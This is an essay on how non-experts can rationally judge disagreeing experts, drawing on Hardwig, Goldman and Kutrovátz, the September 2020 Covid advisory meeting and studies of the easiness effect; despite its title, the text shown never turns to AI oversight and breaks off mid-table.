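# Contextual knowledge: how non-experts can judge experts, and whether overseers can judge AI systems the same way

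## Depending on people whose work one cannot check

Most people believe what they do about medicine, the climate or the safety of bridges because somebody else has looked into it. Philosophers call this epistemic dependence, which means relying on other people for beliefs whose evidence one does not have or could not assess. Laypeople often have to decide which expert to believe without the knowledge that would settle the matter. A layperson here is anyone outside the field in question, so a chemist is a layperson in economics. One proposed solution is contextual knowledge, a term the philosopher Gábor Kutrovátz (2010) used in *Knowing with Experts* for what a person can learn about experts and their claims, such as how they argue or what interests they have, without learning their subject.

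### A decision in September 2020

On the evening of Sunday 20 September 2020, with Covid-19 cases rising again, the British Prime Minister, Boris Johnson, met a small group of scientists. The question on the agenda was whether the government should intervene now and, if so, how (UK Covid-19 Inquiry, *Covid-19 Small Group Scientific Discussion*, 2023). Sir Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, explained the choice of speakers in his witness statement to the Inquiry (2023). Johnson had grown sceptical about new restrictions and was interested in scientists who opposed them, so his advisers thought he should hear the rival views directly.

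John Edmunds, a professor at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine, wanted a large package of measures at once. In *The second wave and the urgent need to tighten social-distance measures* (Edmunds, 2020), he wrote that the epidemic was doubling every seven to eight days. He said that only about 7% of the population had caught the virus and around 50,000 people had died, and that letting it spread through the other 93% would cause around half a million deaths.

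Sunetra Gupta, professor of theoretical epidemiology at Oxford, asked in her briefing note why Covid-19 should call for extraordinary measures when influenza did not, and proposed tests to compare their risks. If Covid-19 proved deadlier, she wrote, the government could shield the vulnerable while people at low risk built up immunity. She suspected that immunity was already helping to keep infections down, but said that nobody could measure how far it had spread because there was no reliable marker of past exposure. If she was right about that, Edmunds's 7% figure would also be less reliable.

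Edmunds and Gupta were both professors of epidemiology at well-known universities. Johnson could follow the rough arithmetic behind Edmunds's figure of half a million deaths, but he could not check the 7% or tell whether Gupta's doubts about measurement were serious or marginal.

### Hardwig's argument for deference

The phrase "epistemic dependence" comes from the philosopher John Hardwig. His paper *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) begins with a list of things he believed without having the evidence, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car kept stalling because the carburettor needed rebuilding. He could imagine collecting the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them.

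In Hardwig's account of such beliefs, a layperson B has good reasons to think that an expert A has good reasons to believe a claim p. B knows that A has carried out the inquiry that p requires, but Hardwig denied that this is evidence for p itself. Hearing of A's work does not strengthen the case for p, and a chain of people vouching for one another has to end with someone who holds the evidence. Some readers will still want to call a good doctor's opinion evidence, and Hardwig thought the choice of word mattered little as long as one grants that B's reasons depend on A's.

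B has not done the inquiry, may lack the talent to do it, and may be unable to assess A's evidence or even understand it. Hardwig, who had struggled with first-year calculus, said he was in this position with relativity. He still considered B's belief rational, because he found the alternative absurd. If only first-hand evidence made a belief rational, people would become less rational as their society learned more, since each of them would be missing more of the relevant evidence.

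B could perhaps avoid depending on an expert for one topic by studying it. Hardwig objected to thinking for oneself as a general policy, which he traced to Kant and Descartes. He argued that a person who followed it everywhere would end up with crude and untested beliefs, worse than the ones they would get by deferring to experts. Checking up on the expert does not help much either. B may catch an obvious quack by asking good questions, but would generally need to know what doctors know to confirm a suspicion that a doctor is incompetent. B can ask another physician, C, which local cardiologist is best, but then B depends on C's word about A as well as on A.

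Hardwig concluded that the rational layperson usually defers to experts, adopting their judgement in place of his or her own. The philosopher Thomas Grundmann, in *Experts*, gives a strict version of deference, in which a layperson who treats someone as an authority accepts that person's judgement regardless of any other reasons the layperson has bearing on the question. Hardwig's version is nearly as demanding. The layperson may raise objections, but only the expert and the expert's colleagues can judge whether the objections are good, and the layperson must accept their ruling even when an objection still looks sound. In a later paper (1991), Hardwig described such trust as "at least partially blind", a phrase that the epistemologist Alvin Goldman criticised in *Experts* (2001).

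### Scientists depend on one another too

Experts also depend on people whose work they cannot check, and Hardwig's main example comes from physics. He reproduced the first page of a paper, submitted in 1983, on the production of charmed particles, which are short-lived products of high-energy collisions. The paper lists 99 authors. One of them, William Bugg, told him that making and improving the equipment took about 50 person-years and that collecting the data took perhaps 50 more. Five groups in different places then looked through more than two million pictures and measured 300,000 interesting events, from which they isolated 47 charm events.

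No single person could have done this, and many of the 99 would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in the paper. All of them were experimentalists, so none could revise the theory if the result required it, and most theorists could not have run the experiment. Hardwig admitted that the case was extreme, though not by the standards of the field. Of 42 articles on elementary particles that *Physical Review Letters* published over three months in 1983, only five had a single author.

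He concluded that either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or the community knows it and no individual does. He left readers to choose, though he thought the second option might be easier to accept. For choosing between experts, the more useful result is that a physicist can be a layperson with respect to much of her own paper.

### The exception for bias and bad faith

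Hardwig allowed laypeople one rational ground for refusing to defer to an expert. They can object that the expert has an interest in the outcome, is lying, won't admit a mistake for fear of losing standing, or is covering for colleagues or giving in to pressure from them. Hardwig thought such ad hominem arguments, which attack the speaker instead of the claim, were sometimes fair, although logic textbooks usually treat them as fallacies. He also thought they were more important for laypeople than for the expert's peers. Peers can test a biased colleague's arguments and find the fault. A layperson can only accept or reject the arguments, and so has more reason to ask about the person offering them.

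The exception matters because a non-expert can use it without understanding the expert's field. As Kutrovátz points out, a charge of this kind concerns the circumstances in which someone makes a claim, not the claim's content, and people can know about the first without being able to assess the second. A patient who knows nothing about surgery can still learn that a surgeon earns a fee for each operation, which is relevant to the surgeon's advice.

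Hardwig called the exception often important but did not build on it, though his own argument arguably needs him to. He holds that a layperson who relies on an expert is rational only if the layperson has good reasons to think the expert has done the necessary inquiry. In a footnote, he says that people can generally tell who is engaged in sustained, relevant inquiry, though sometimes with real difficulty. Laypeople have to make that judgement without the expert's expertise. Yet a few pages later he writes that a layperson who does not know the expert's reasons is in no position to determine whether the person really is an expert. This is hard to reconcile with the footnote, because if the footnote is right, laypeople can already do a little of that assessment.

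### When experts disagree and time is short

Deference is also difficult when experts disagree, because, as Hardwig conceded, the layperson has no method for deciding between them. He thought the rational course was to suspend belief or, if that is impossible or undesirable, to settle on a view by some "admittedly nonrational" route. He added that a layperson who could rank the experts might follow the best of them, but that the best sometimes disagree as well. He insisted only that a patient who faces conflicting medical opinions should not make his own diagnosis.

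For early prostate cancer, urologists often recommend surgery while radiation oncologists prefer radiation, according to *Influence of Men's Personality and Social Support on Treatment Decision-Making*. Men in that study who saw a radiation oncologist as well as other doctors were more likely to choose radiation, even after the researchers adjusted for age, tumour risk and other illnesses. The paper also cites an analysis of 85,088 patients that found a strong association between the type of specialist a man saw and the treatment he received. Patients' own preferences may explain part of this association, since a man already inclined towards radiation has a reason to see a radiation oncologist. But if a man simply defers to his doctor, his treatment may depend on which specialist he was referred to.

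Suspending belief also has a downside when a decision is due. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans, whom Kutrovátz cites, observed that politics moves faster than scientific consensus forms. In September 2020, if Edmunds was right about the doubling time, waiting a fortnight for the experts to agree would have meant roughly four times as many cases.

Looking for what the speakers had in common would not have helped Johnson either. Vallance recalled in his statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that none of them argued against some further action, but that left open nearly everything a government has to decide. Four days after they spoke, Johnson introduced a 10pm curfew on pubs, cafés and restaurants, and a second national lockdown followed on 5 November. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* later concluded that a short "circuit breaker" lockdown in late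 September or early October could have made the November one shorter, or possibly unnecessary. That conclusion favours Edmunds's side of the argument, but it came years too late to inform the decision.

### The novice and the two experts

Hardwig discussed disagreement among experts in one paragraph, and Goldman made it his focus. In what Goldman called the novice/2-expert problem, two putative experts disagree in front of a novice who has no opinions about the subject or does not trust the ones he has. Goldman asked whether the novice can have good grounds for believing one more than the other while remaining a novice. Scientists can judge other scientists more easily because they can compare a colleague's answers with their own.

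Goldman found an earlier version of the problem in Plato's *Charmides*, where Socrates asks whether a man can examine someone who claims to know something and find out whether he does, and whether he can tell a real doctor from an impostor. Socrates' question concerns a single claimant, but when two claimants disagree, the novice may be satisfied that both are genuine, as Johnson presumably was, and still not know whom to believe.

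Goldman considered only cognitive experts, people whose expertise lies in knowledge, unlike violinists or billiards players. He defined such an expert as someone who holds many more true beliefs about a domain, or fewer false ones, than the vast majority of people. The expert must also have a substantial body of true beliefs, so being slightly less wrong than everyone else is not enough, and must have the skill to use those beliefs to answer new questions. A person can have a reputation for expertise without being an expert.

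Defining an expert in terms of truth does not help a novice identify one, since anyone who could tell which professor held the true beliefs about immunity would not need either professor. Largely for this reason, Hardwig tied the word "expert" to sustained inquiry instead. Grundmann objects to the truth-based definition for a different reason. He imagines Max, who cannot do advanced mathematics but can immediately get the answer to any mathematical question from a friend who is a world-famous mathematician. Max can learn as many mathematical truths as he likes, but this does not make him a mathematician. Grundmann therefore requires that an expert have more evidence than most people, reason better from it, and reach a sufficient level of competence by doing so. He thinks laypeople can often infer the first two from the fact that someone works as a scientist, but the third is harder to establish.

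Goldman also distinguishes esoteric statements, whose truth only experts can now assess, from exoteric statements, whose truth a layperson can assess. Some esoteric statements use vocabulary that the novice does not understand, but others are in plain language, such as the claim that 7% of a population has caught a virus. Whether a statement is esoteric depends on the time and place. Goldman gives the example of a prediction that there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Only an astronomer could assess it in 2000, but anyone in Santa Fe will be able to on the day itself. Goldman bases his case for judging experts by their track records on this change.

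These distinctions allowed Goldman to answer Hardwig. The novice lacks the expert's reasons for believing p, which Goldman labelled R, but may have other reasons, labelled R*, for thinking that one expert's case is better than the other's. Goldman did not say that novices always have such reasons or can easily find them, only that Hardwig had passed over the possibility too quickly. Kutrovátz added that a lay judgement of an expert is rational and informed only when its criteria differ from the ones the expert uses.

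## Substantial and contextual knowledge, and when lay judgement is rational

In *Knowing with Experts*, Kutrovátz argues that laypeople must judge experts by different criteria. The argument rests on a distinction between contextual knowledge and substantial knowledge. Substantial knowledge is the knowledge of a subject that experts use to make and defend their claims, such as a surgeon's understanding of how a heart valve fails. A patient who knows where the surgeon trained, or how many of her earlier patients recovered, has contextual knowledge.

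### The argument step by step

Kutrovátz did not number his steps, but they are roughly these:

1. Experts in a domain have access to it that other people lack.
2. Laypeople depend on experts for their beliefs about the domain. Experts often disagree, so laypeople have to choose between them.
3. Laypeople cannot choose rationally by the criteria that experts use in making their claims, because applying those criteria takes the access that laypeople lack.
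4. So a layperson's choice is rational and informed only if it rests on other criteria.
5. Those other criteria draw on contextual knowledge.

Kutrovátz's point about access comes from his account of expertise, which requires at least that experts have experience and that few other people have the skill or knowledge that comes with it. Reading was an important form of expertise a thousand years ago, he wrote, but no longer counts because nearly everybody can do it. Collins and Evans count even speaking one's native language as a kind of expertise. Kutrovátz left such skills out because people do not depend on experts for what they can do themselves.

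To show that laypeople have to choose, he drew on a change in how researchers describe the public. An older "deficit model" treated laypeople as ignorant of science and needing to be taught it. In the "contextual model" that has widely replaced it, people bring scientists questions from their own lives, such as which foods or activities are healthy. Scientists still disagree about many of these questions, though they agree about things few people need to know, such as how pendulums move.

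Kutrovátz argued that if choosing between experts depended on scientific knowledge, laypeople would have to know more science than the scientists, who have not settled the question either. This is a good reason to doubt that laypeople could solve the problem by studying more. If Boris Johnson had mastered epidemiology by September 2020, he would have become a third party to the dispute between Edmunds and Gupta.

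The argument shows only that a rational lay choice would have to use other criteria, not that any lay choice is rational. A reader could accept every step and still think, as Hardwig did, that laypeople who choose between divided experts do so nonrationally. The philosopher of law Scott Brewer came close to that view in *Scientific expert testimony and intellectual due process* (1998). He imagined two groups of mathematicians who disagree about whether Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem, and a panel of about twelve non-mathematicians who hear both sides and decide. Brewer thought American courts do something disturbingly similar when jurors choose between scientific witnesses. The jurors go by credentials, reputation and demeanour, all of which are contextual, and he judged the results to be "only epistemically arbitrary judgments".

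### Knowing with experts

Kutrovátz was more hopeful. He distinguished knowing something directly from knowing it "with" others. A patient with good grounds for trusting her cardiologist can know that she needs a new heart valve, even though she can't read the scan that shows it. She knows it with the cardiologist, without needing the cardiologist's medical knowledge.

He did not rank direct knowledge above indirect knowledge in importance or even reliability, because people use the two in different situations and need different skills for each. He also thought people who depend on experts keep more autonomy than Hardwig allowed. The patient who no longer judges the scan herself, for example, still has to decide whose reading to accept.

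Scientists also rely on one another for what they know, as Hardwig's particle physicists did. Kutrovátz therefore holds that scientists, like the public, need contextual knowledge.

### What the account assumes

Kutrovátz described how people should judge experts, which may differ from how they do. He wanted people to be rationally convinced by an expert, not merely persuaded. This presupposes that paying attention to some features of experts leads people to better choices.

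He also assumed that people get better with experience at judging experts. He called this skill meta-expertise, and he limited it to things people can consciously practise. He therefore ignored most of an expert's demeanour, such as how confident or sincere she seems, because he thought audiences respond to it unconsciously. He left out the speed of an expert's replies for a similar reason, though he granted that such cues are sometimes informative.

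His third assumption was that everyday social skill is not enough. Collins and Evans had argued that ordinary social understanding lets people in Western societies work out that astrology is not a science, that the moon landings were real and that the cold fusion experiments failed. Kutrovátz thought these examples worked only for people who were already well informed. Most people have some idea of how politics, business and sport work, but few know much about science as a social system. People may know more of the science they learned at school than about how scientists publish, gain positions or reach a consensus.

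People would therefore have to learn how science works, which Kutrovátz admitted might seem too much to ask. He thought it would still take less effort than learning the sciences themselves, because everyone can build on their experience of social arrangements. He gave no evidence for this comparison, but another reason to believe it is that knowing what peer review involves helps in disputes about vaccines, diets and earthquakes, whereas knowing virology helps in only the first.

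### What Kutrovátz conceded

Kutrovátz doubted that anyone ever judges an expert's claim by substantial knowledge alone. Sociologists of science had found that only the few people closest to a piece of research fully understand it, so even peers take some of it on trust. Referees who do not know an author's name are still influenced by non-technical considerations. The share of a judgement that rests on contextual knowledge grows quickly with the judge's distance from the field. A virologist assessing Edmunds's paper would have relied on some contextual knowledge, and Johnson would have needed much more.

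Kutrovátz made a more serious concession when he said he was adopting "without further arguments" the view that good criteria make people's choices more reliable. He regarded the question as at least as practical as theoretical. His paper therefore gives a reason for laypeople to use different criteria from experts, but no evidence that the criteria he lists identify the better expert more often than chance.

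Kutrovátz also conceded that faults in an expert's argument mostly give a layperson reasons for doubt. If one expert contradicts herself, that doesn't show that her rival is right. But he argued that a layperson who has to choose between two experts can still count the fault against the one who made it.

### Sorting the criteria

Kutrovátz took his examples of contextual knowledge from earlier lists. Brewer described four routes by which a non-expert might evaluate expert testimony, and Goldman named five sources of evidence. Collins and Evans's "periodic table" of kinds of expertise includes several ways of judging other experts. The reading notes *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises* (2009) give examples of the more technical ones, such as an architect who can recommend tiles without having laid any. The table below groups all of these by the knowledge they mainly require.

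| Author | Mainly substantial | Mainly contextual |
|---|---|---|
| Brewer | Second-guessing the content of the expert's argument | Checking the argument's general logic; demeanour; credentials and reputation |
| Goldman | Assessing the argument directly | Assessing how the expert argues; agreement from other experts; appraisals by people who evaluate experts, including credentials; interests and biases; track record |
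| Collins and Evans | Judging work one understands without practising it (the architect); judging others in one's own field (peer review); applying expertise from one field to another (a physicist running a telescope project) | Everyday social judgement; local knowledge of the people involved; credentials; track record; experience |

Some entries could arguably go in either column. For instance, to score an expert's track record, a layperson has to know whether the expert's past answers were right, which is knowledge about the subject. The record can still count as contextual when laypeople can eventually see the answer for themselves, as in Goldman's eclipse example.

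A layperson who relies on agreement among experts or on someone's credentials is relying on judgements that other people have already made using substantial knowledge. A university examines a doctor on medicine before it gives her a degree. Her patient needs to know only that the doctor has the degree and what sort of university awards it.

There is much less agreement about which criteria are best. Kutrovátz reports that Brewer considered credentials the most reliable of his four routes, while Collins and Evans ranked them as the least reliable of theirs and preferred experience. Even so, Brewer thought that jurors who went by credentials chose arbitrarily. Goldman thought track records might be the novice's best evidence. Kutrovátz does not address reliability, and these disagreements make that omission harder to overlook, because calling a criterion contextual does not settle whether it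 works.

### Reasons about the subject and reasons about the expert

Goldman approached the same problem by distinguishing the expert's reasons (R) for believing a claim p from a layperson's reasons (R*) for trusting the expert. In Edmunds's case, R would include whatever data supported the 7% figure. Hardwig had already required laypeople to have reasons of the R* kind before deferring to anyone.

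One of Goldman's examples shows how much contextual knowledge can matter. A man sits in his parked car with his eyes closed while someone nearby describes the make and colour of each passing car. He has no reason to doubt the descriptions. Then he opens his eyes and sees that the speaker is blindfolded and not facing the road. He has learned nothing about the earlier cars, but he no longer has good reason to believe what he heard about them.

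Getting from R* to a belief about p takes two inferences. Suppose a novice watches a debate in which one expert answers every objection and the other answers none. The novice infers that the first expert probably knows more, because this would best explain the difference. He then infers that this expert is more likely to be right about p. Goldman called this indirect justification. The novice would have direct justification if he could assess the premises himself and judge how well they support the conclusion. In the indirect case, he has to hear some of the premises to follow the debate, but he doesn't need to know the expert's grounds for believing them.

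Either inference can go wrong. The first expert may have won the debate because she had practised more, or she may know more and still be wrong on this occasion.

R* and contextual knowledge overlap but are not the same. Goldman's distinction is about what a reason supports, and Kutrovátz's is about what a person has to know in order to have it. A statistician who catches an economist making an elementary statistical mistake has a reason to doubt the economist's competence, which is a reason about the expert, but she needed some of the economist's own technical knowledge to find the mistake.

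### Whether the criteria have to differ

The statistician also raises a problem for Kutrovátz's main claim. If laypeople can sometimes check part of an expert's case by the expert's own standards, rational lay judgement does not always need different criteria.

Edmunds's estimate of half a million deaths is an example. His figures of 50,000 deaths and 7% infected imply roughly 660,000 more deaths if everyone else catches the virus. Epidemics usually end before everyone is infected, so half a million was about right. If Edmunds had written five million by mistake, Johnson could have caught the error by multiplying, as another epidemiologist would.

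In response to cases like this, Kutrovátz argued that letting laypeople second-guess the substance of an expert's argument blurs the line between laypeople and experts. This answer risks making the claim true by definition, because if anyone who can check a step stops being a layperson with respect to it, no layperson could ever provide a counterexample. He also suggested that any second-guessing that does go on is really contextual. That does not fit the example, because multiplying 50,000 by 93 and dividing by 7 involves no facts about Edmunds.

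It seems better to draw the line between statements than between people. Matthew Bennett (2022), in *Judging Expert Trustworthiness*, warns against assuming that people are either wholly ignorant novices or knowledgeable experts, and points out that a novice can do some basic research. Johnson could check the multiplication but not the 7%. For statements like the 7% figure, he needed criteria other than the epidemiologists' own. The objection doesn't refute this weaker version of Kutrovátz's claim. The weaker version also fits Kutrovátz's view that the further someone is from a field, the larger the share of their judgement that rests on contextual knowledge.

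The weaker claim still covers most of what matters in a dispute. Goldman presumed that statements laypeople cannot assess make up a large part of most expert arguments, and added that laypeople are poorly equipped to judge how well the evidence supports the conclusion. Two competent experts who disagreed only about a multiplication would probably have settled it before anyone asked a layperson to choose between them.

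*Expertise and public policy* (Thomas and Buckmaster, 2013), an Australian parliamentary guide, takes the stronger position. It argues that policymakers without technical expertise can appraise experts only by social judgement, which helps them decide who to believe when they cannot decide what to believe. Yet the first question it recommends they ask is whether they can make sense of the arguments. Those who can are already judging some of the substance.

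Experts also look at credentials and reputation when they judge their colleagues, so a layperson who does the same is not using a criterion unknown to experts. But Kutrovátz requires lay criteria to differ from the ones experts use in making their claims. An epidemiologist, for example, does not use colleagues' credentials to estimate infections.

### Why a different criterion is not enough

Suppose that a juror always believes the taller of two expert witnesses. Scientists don't use height to establish results, and anyone can see who is taller, so the juror's criterion is different from the experts' and easy to apply. But it is useless unless taller experts are more likely to be right. Kutrovátz said that lay judgement is rational *only* when the criteria differ, so he doesn't have to approve of the juror's method, but his requirement can't explain what is wrong with it.

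The requirement does ensure that laypeople can apply the criterion. But how easily they can apply a criterion often doesn't match how strongly it indicates expertise. In a survey article also called *Experts*, Anna-Maria Asunta Eder and Peter Brössel rate skill in argument, along with track record, as perhaps the strongest sign of expertise when experts judge each other, but of minimal use to laypeople, who often cannot assess it. Height has the opposite problem, because laypeople can easily assess it but it is a weak sign of expertise.

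The juror's criterion fails because it does not track the truth. Goldman supplies a way to measure this. He used a ratio of two likelihoods, now usually called a likelihood ratio, to work out how much one expert's belief in a claim should count as evidence for it. The same calculation applies to any sign that an expert is right:

likelihood ratio = (how often the sign appears when the expert is right) ÷ (how often it appears when the expert is wrong)

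Multiplying the odds that the expert is right by this ratio gives the new odds after someone observes the sign. In an invented example, a sign appears in 60% of cases where the expert is right and 20% of cases where the expert is wrong. Its likelihood ratio is 3, so even odds become 3 to 1, or a probability of 75%. Counting gives the same result. Among 100 experts who are right and 100 who are wrong, 60 and 20 show the sign, so 60 of the 80 who show it are right.

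Being tall is presumably equally common in both groups, so its ratio is 1 and it leaves the odds unchanged. Eder and Brössel report that philosophers generally assume no criterion can identify experts with certainty, so a sign is useful if its ratio is some distance from 1. How much a sign should change someone's opinion also depends on their initial opinion. A layperson who gives an expert only a 10% chance of being right should raise that to 25% after seeing the invented sign.

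When two experts contradict each other and one of them must be right, the layperson can compare them. If only the first expert shows the sign, the odds are 6 to 1 (about 86%) that the first is right, assuming the odds were even beforehand and whether one expert shows the sign doesn't affect whether the other does. If both show it, the odds stay even. This happens fairly often, as when two witnesses have equally good credentials or equally strong financial interests.

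Thomas and Buckmaster recommend using several criteria together, which can strengthen a judgement. Two signs with a ratio of 3 each would together have a ratio of 9 and raise a probability of 50% to 90%. This holds only if each sign is equally likely to appear with or without the other, both among experts who are right and among those who are wrong. An expert's degree and her membership of a society that admits anyone with that degree would count as one sign.

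### Having a reason to rely on the sign

A sign can be reliable without the layperson knowing that it is. Suppose that, by some accident of recruitment, taller experts were right more often. A juror who trusted the taller expert would choose well, but only by luck. Goldman made a similar point about counting experts, arguing that what a novice should conclude from the numbers depends on what the novice has good grounds for believing about the experts' reliability and independence. The same should hold for any other sign.

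Brewer set a higher standard. He held that a person can avoid choosing arbitrarily between scientific experts only by understanding, in a special sense, the cognitive aims and methods of science. Judges and juries lack this understanding, so they fall back on credentials and demeanour. Kutrovátz also wanted laypeople to understand science better, but he wanted pupils to learn about its institutions and its ways of reaching agreement. He complained that when schools teach about science at all, they often teach philosophers' topics such as verification and falsification, which he thought had little to do with science as scientists practise it.

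The two kinds of knowledge support different judgements. Someone who knows how universities award degrees has a reason to think that a doctorate is a sign of competence. But if both witnesses have doctorates, this person may still be unable to tell which one has followed sound methods, so Brewer's worry still applies. Kutrovátz's kind of knowledge probably helps most when one supposed expert has standing that the other lacks.

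A layperson who needs an expert to say which signs are reliable still depends on an expert, which also threatens a regress. The social theorist Stephen Turner, whom Thomas and Buckmaster discuss, argues that the public often cannot understand experts well enough to tell them apart, and so depends on experts both for knowledge and for deciding which experts to trust.

Ordinary experience may stop the regress in some cases. Goldman suggested that young children could gather evidence that people usually talk about things they are in a position to know about. For example, a child who hears an adult mention a cat can see the cat and see that the adult is looking at it. Goldman did not press the suggestion, and judging an epidemiologist's claims is much harder. Still, the example shows how people might learn that a sign is reliable without first trusting someone who says so.

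### Signs that people can imitate

A sign that tracks the truth today may stop doing so once people know that others rely on it. Goldman reports Brewer's point that demeanour is an especially poor guide where there is a lucrative market for it, as there is among expert witnesses in American courts. Goldman added that well-coached witnesses can seem better informed than they are. It follows from what they said that rational lay judgement requires signs that are hard to fake, though neither listed this as a condition.

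Imitation makes a sign less reliable. In the invented example, 60% of experts who are right and 20% of those who are wrong show the sign at first. If imitation raises the share among those who are wrong to 40%, the likelihood ratio falls from 3 to 1.5, and seeing the sign raises a 50% chance that an expert is right only to 60%. If 60% of those who are wrong show it, the ratio is 1 and a layperson learns nothing from the sign, even though experts who are right show it as often as before. A layperson who learned from experience that the sign was reliable could go on trusting it for years after it had stopped working.

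Reputation has a similar weakness because, as Grundmann notes, charlatans can have it too. This matters less when the reputation is harder to get. A long record of correct public predictions is much harder to fake than a confident manner, which a witness can practise in an afternoon.

### Believing experts and following their advice

Even a sign that meets all these conditions may not settle what a non-expert should do. Bennett distinguishes epistemic trust, which is believing something because an expert says it is so, from recommendation trust, which is believing that one should do something because an expert says so. He describes a 43-year-old woman who has breast cancer, with no evidence that it has spread. She accepts her doctor's account of the possible treatments without checking it elsewhere. The doctor then recommends surgery, radiation and chemotherapy.

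The patient could reasonably believe everything the doctor says about the treatments and still hesitate over his recommendation, if she thinks he does not understand what matters most to her. His credentials and record may be good evidence that he is right about the treatments but weak evidence that he understands her priorities. Johnson faced the same difficulty on a larger scale. Even if he had known for certain that Edmunds was right about the virus, he would still have had to decide how much liberty to give up to slow it.

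## Judging how an expert argues

When experts give their reasons, laypeople can examine the structure of the argument even if they cannot tell whether its premises are true. In *Knowing with Experts*, Kutrovátz listed this first among his examples of contextual knowledge. He argued that the same skills apply in every field where people reason with one another and that they improve with training, so he wanted schools to teach them.

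Laypeople can use these skills only if they hear the argument. Goldman pointed out that an expert may defend her view in full only at a conference or in a journal, while the public reads a short second-hand account in the press.

### Faults that a listener can notice

One route Brewer described is to test an expert's reasoning against "general canons of rational evidentiary support", which are rules that a good argument in any subject must follow. An expert breaks them by contradicting herself or by ignoring a basic distinction, such as the one between causing something and not preventing it. For example, a listener needs no biochemistry to see the mistake in arguing that a vitamin causes colds because people who took it still caught them.

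Kutrovátz added faults in how people conduct a dispute, such as attacking a distorted version of the opponent's view (a straw man) or changing the subject. A hypothetical example shows how an outsider might notice such faults. Two engineers, Ames and Boyd, disagree in front of a town council about an old steel bridge. Boyd has found cracks in the girders and wants to ban lorries. Ames says lorries can keep using the bridge. The councillors know nothing about metal fatigue, but they might notice that Ames argues badly.

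| Fault | What Ames tells the council | What a councillor can notice |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | The cracks have not grown since 2019. Later, he says that repairs in 2022 slowed their growth. | If the cracks were not growing, the repairs had no growth to slow. |
| Circularity | The bridge is sound because his inspection found it sound. The inspection was accurate because the bridge is sound. | Each claim rests only on the other. |
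| Missing support | Cracks of this length are harmless. | When someone asks why, he repeats the claim and offers no test, measurement or standard. |
| Straw man | Closing the bridge would cut off the hospital. | Boyd proposed to ban lorries, not to close the bridge. |
| Evasion | Asked how fast the cracks are growing, he lists the bridges he has inspected. | His answer contains no rate. |
| Shifting the burden of proof | Boyd has not proved that the bridge will fail, so it is safe. | Ames has made a claim of his own and given no evidence for it. |

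Noticing these faults mostly takes attention and a good memory. The councillors cannot judge whether cracks of that length are harmless, but they can see that Ames gave no reason to think so. Boyd can help by reminding them what Ames said an hour earlier, and they can check the minutes instead of taking Boyd's word for it.

Outsiders will sometimes see a fault in an expert's argument where there is none. Kutrovátz admitted that the more technical a subject is, the harder outsiders find it to separate the form of an argument from its content. For example, an economist might say that unemployment fell last year and that fewer people had jobs. Both statements can be true, because official unemployment figures usually leave out people who have stopped looking for work, but a listener who did not know this would wrongly count them as a contradiction.

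It can also be unclear who should carry the burden of proof. Sunetra Gupta asked why Covid-19 needed measures that influenza did not. Her question will seem fair to anyone who thinks a government must justify restrictions before imposing them, but someone who thinks a government should act on any credible threat could accuse her of shifting the burden. Epidemiology cannot settle which view is right. But Gupta did propose tests to compare the two diseases, whereas Ames offered the council no tests.

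### From a better performance to a true conclusion

A councillor can reject Ames's argument after finding one broken step, but would have to assess every step to be directly justified, in Goldman's sense, in accepting its conclusion. This helps to explain why faults mostly give laypeople reasons for doubt, as Kutrovátz conceded. A fault in an argument doesn't show that its conclusion is false, however. Ames's circular argument gave the council no reason to believe that the bridge is safe, but the bridge may still be safe.

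In indirect justification, a non-expert infers from an expert's better performance in an argument that she has greater expertise, and from her expertise that her conclusion is true. Goldman thought that when only one of two experts manages to rebut the other, this is a sign, though not a conclusive one, that she has more information or a better method of using it.

To infer expertise from how well someone argues, a novice has to rule out other explanations for the performance. The winner may have had more practice at arguing, and the loser may be a poor speaker or may have run out of time, since an objection that takes ten seconds to raise can take ten minutes to answer. The novice is also counting *apparent* rebuttals, some of which may be nonsense.

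The second inference can fail even when the winner knows the right answer, because she may not believe what she says in the debate. In *Living with Ignorance in a World of Experts*, the philosopher Alexander Guerrero treats an expert's sincerity as separate from her knowledge. For example, a company with a bad product has good reason to hire a knowledgeable person to defend it.

Because the novice needs both inferences, the result is weaker than either of them. Suppose that the expert who wins the exchange knows more than her opponent 80% of the time, and that the more knowledgeable of two experts who disagree is right 70% of the time. If one of them must be right, and winning is linked to being right only through knowledge, then:

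probability that the winner is right = (0.8 × 0.7) + (0.2 × 0.3) = 0.62

The second term covers cases where the winner knows less but is right anyway. These figures are invented, but they show how two fairly good inferences can combine into one that is not much better than a coin toss.

### Quick and confident answers

Goldman also gave a little weight to how quickly and smoothly an expert replies, since a quick, smooth reply may mean she has met the objection before and worked out her answer. He called such signs "far more tenuous" than the pattern of rebuttals. Kutrovátz thought quickness was often strongly misleading and left it out. He kept what he called dialectical attitude, which covers the moves people make in a dispute, such as misstating an opponent's view.

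Brewer's warning about the market for demeanour supports Kutrovátz's decision, at least for courts. Goldman thought this market was already thriving in the time of the sophists, the paid teachers of rhetoric in ancient Greece.

Judgements of manner can also be unfair. Guerrero observes that people use a stranger's dress, vocabulary and apparent social position to decide whether to trust them. Salespeople exploit this habit. Guerrero compares the judgements to stereotypes, which may be right in many cases and badly wrong in others, and notes that they often match prejudices about race, gender and class.

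Goldman's view is easier to defend when nobody has had a reason to rehearse. A doctor who gives a clear answer to a patient's unexpected question has probably thought about it before. In a planned confrontation, a layperson would probably do better to read a transcript, which would remove most of Ames's charm but still show every fault listed in the table.

### Experiments with easy explanations

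A transcript would not protect readers from smooth writing, which psychologists have studied more closely. In 2017 Lisa Scharrer and colleagues at the University of Münster published an experiment on what they call the easiness effect, laypeople's tendency to trust a scientific claim, and their own judgement of it, more when the explanation is easy to follow. According to Chemistry World's *Research has opened the debate on science communication in the post-truth era*, 73 people without medical training read two technical and two popular articles on health questions, such as whether ginger helps aching muscles. The British Psychological Society reported that after reading the popular articles, participants agreed more with the claims, were more confident that they understood the issue, and were less likely to say they needed to consult an expert. Scharrer's team thought this was because easy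 texts lack the jargon that reminds readers how complicated a subject is.

Chemistry World criticised the study for its small sample and moderate effect. Psychologists at the University of Cologne later ran a larger test, reported in *A new dimension of simplified science communication* (2025). They showed four animated videos about real psychology studies to 179 students who did not study psychology. One randomly assigned group heard summaries in plain language, and the other heard the original scientific abstracts. The students rated each video from 1 to 7.

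| Average rating | Plain language | Scientific abstract |
|---|---|---|
| The summary is easy to understand | 5.68 | 5.13 |
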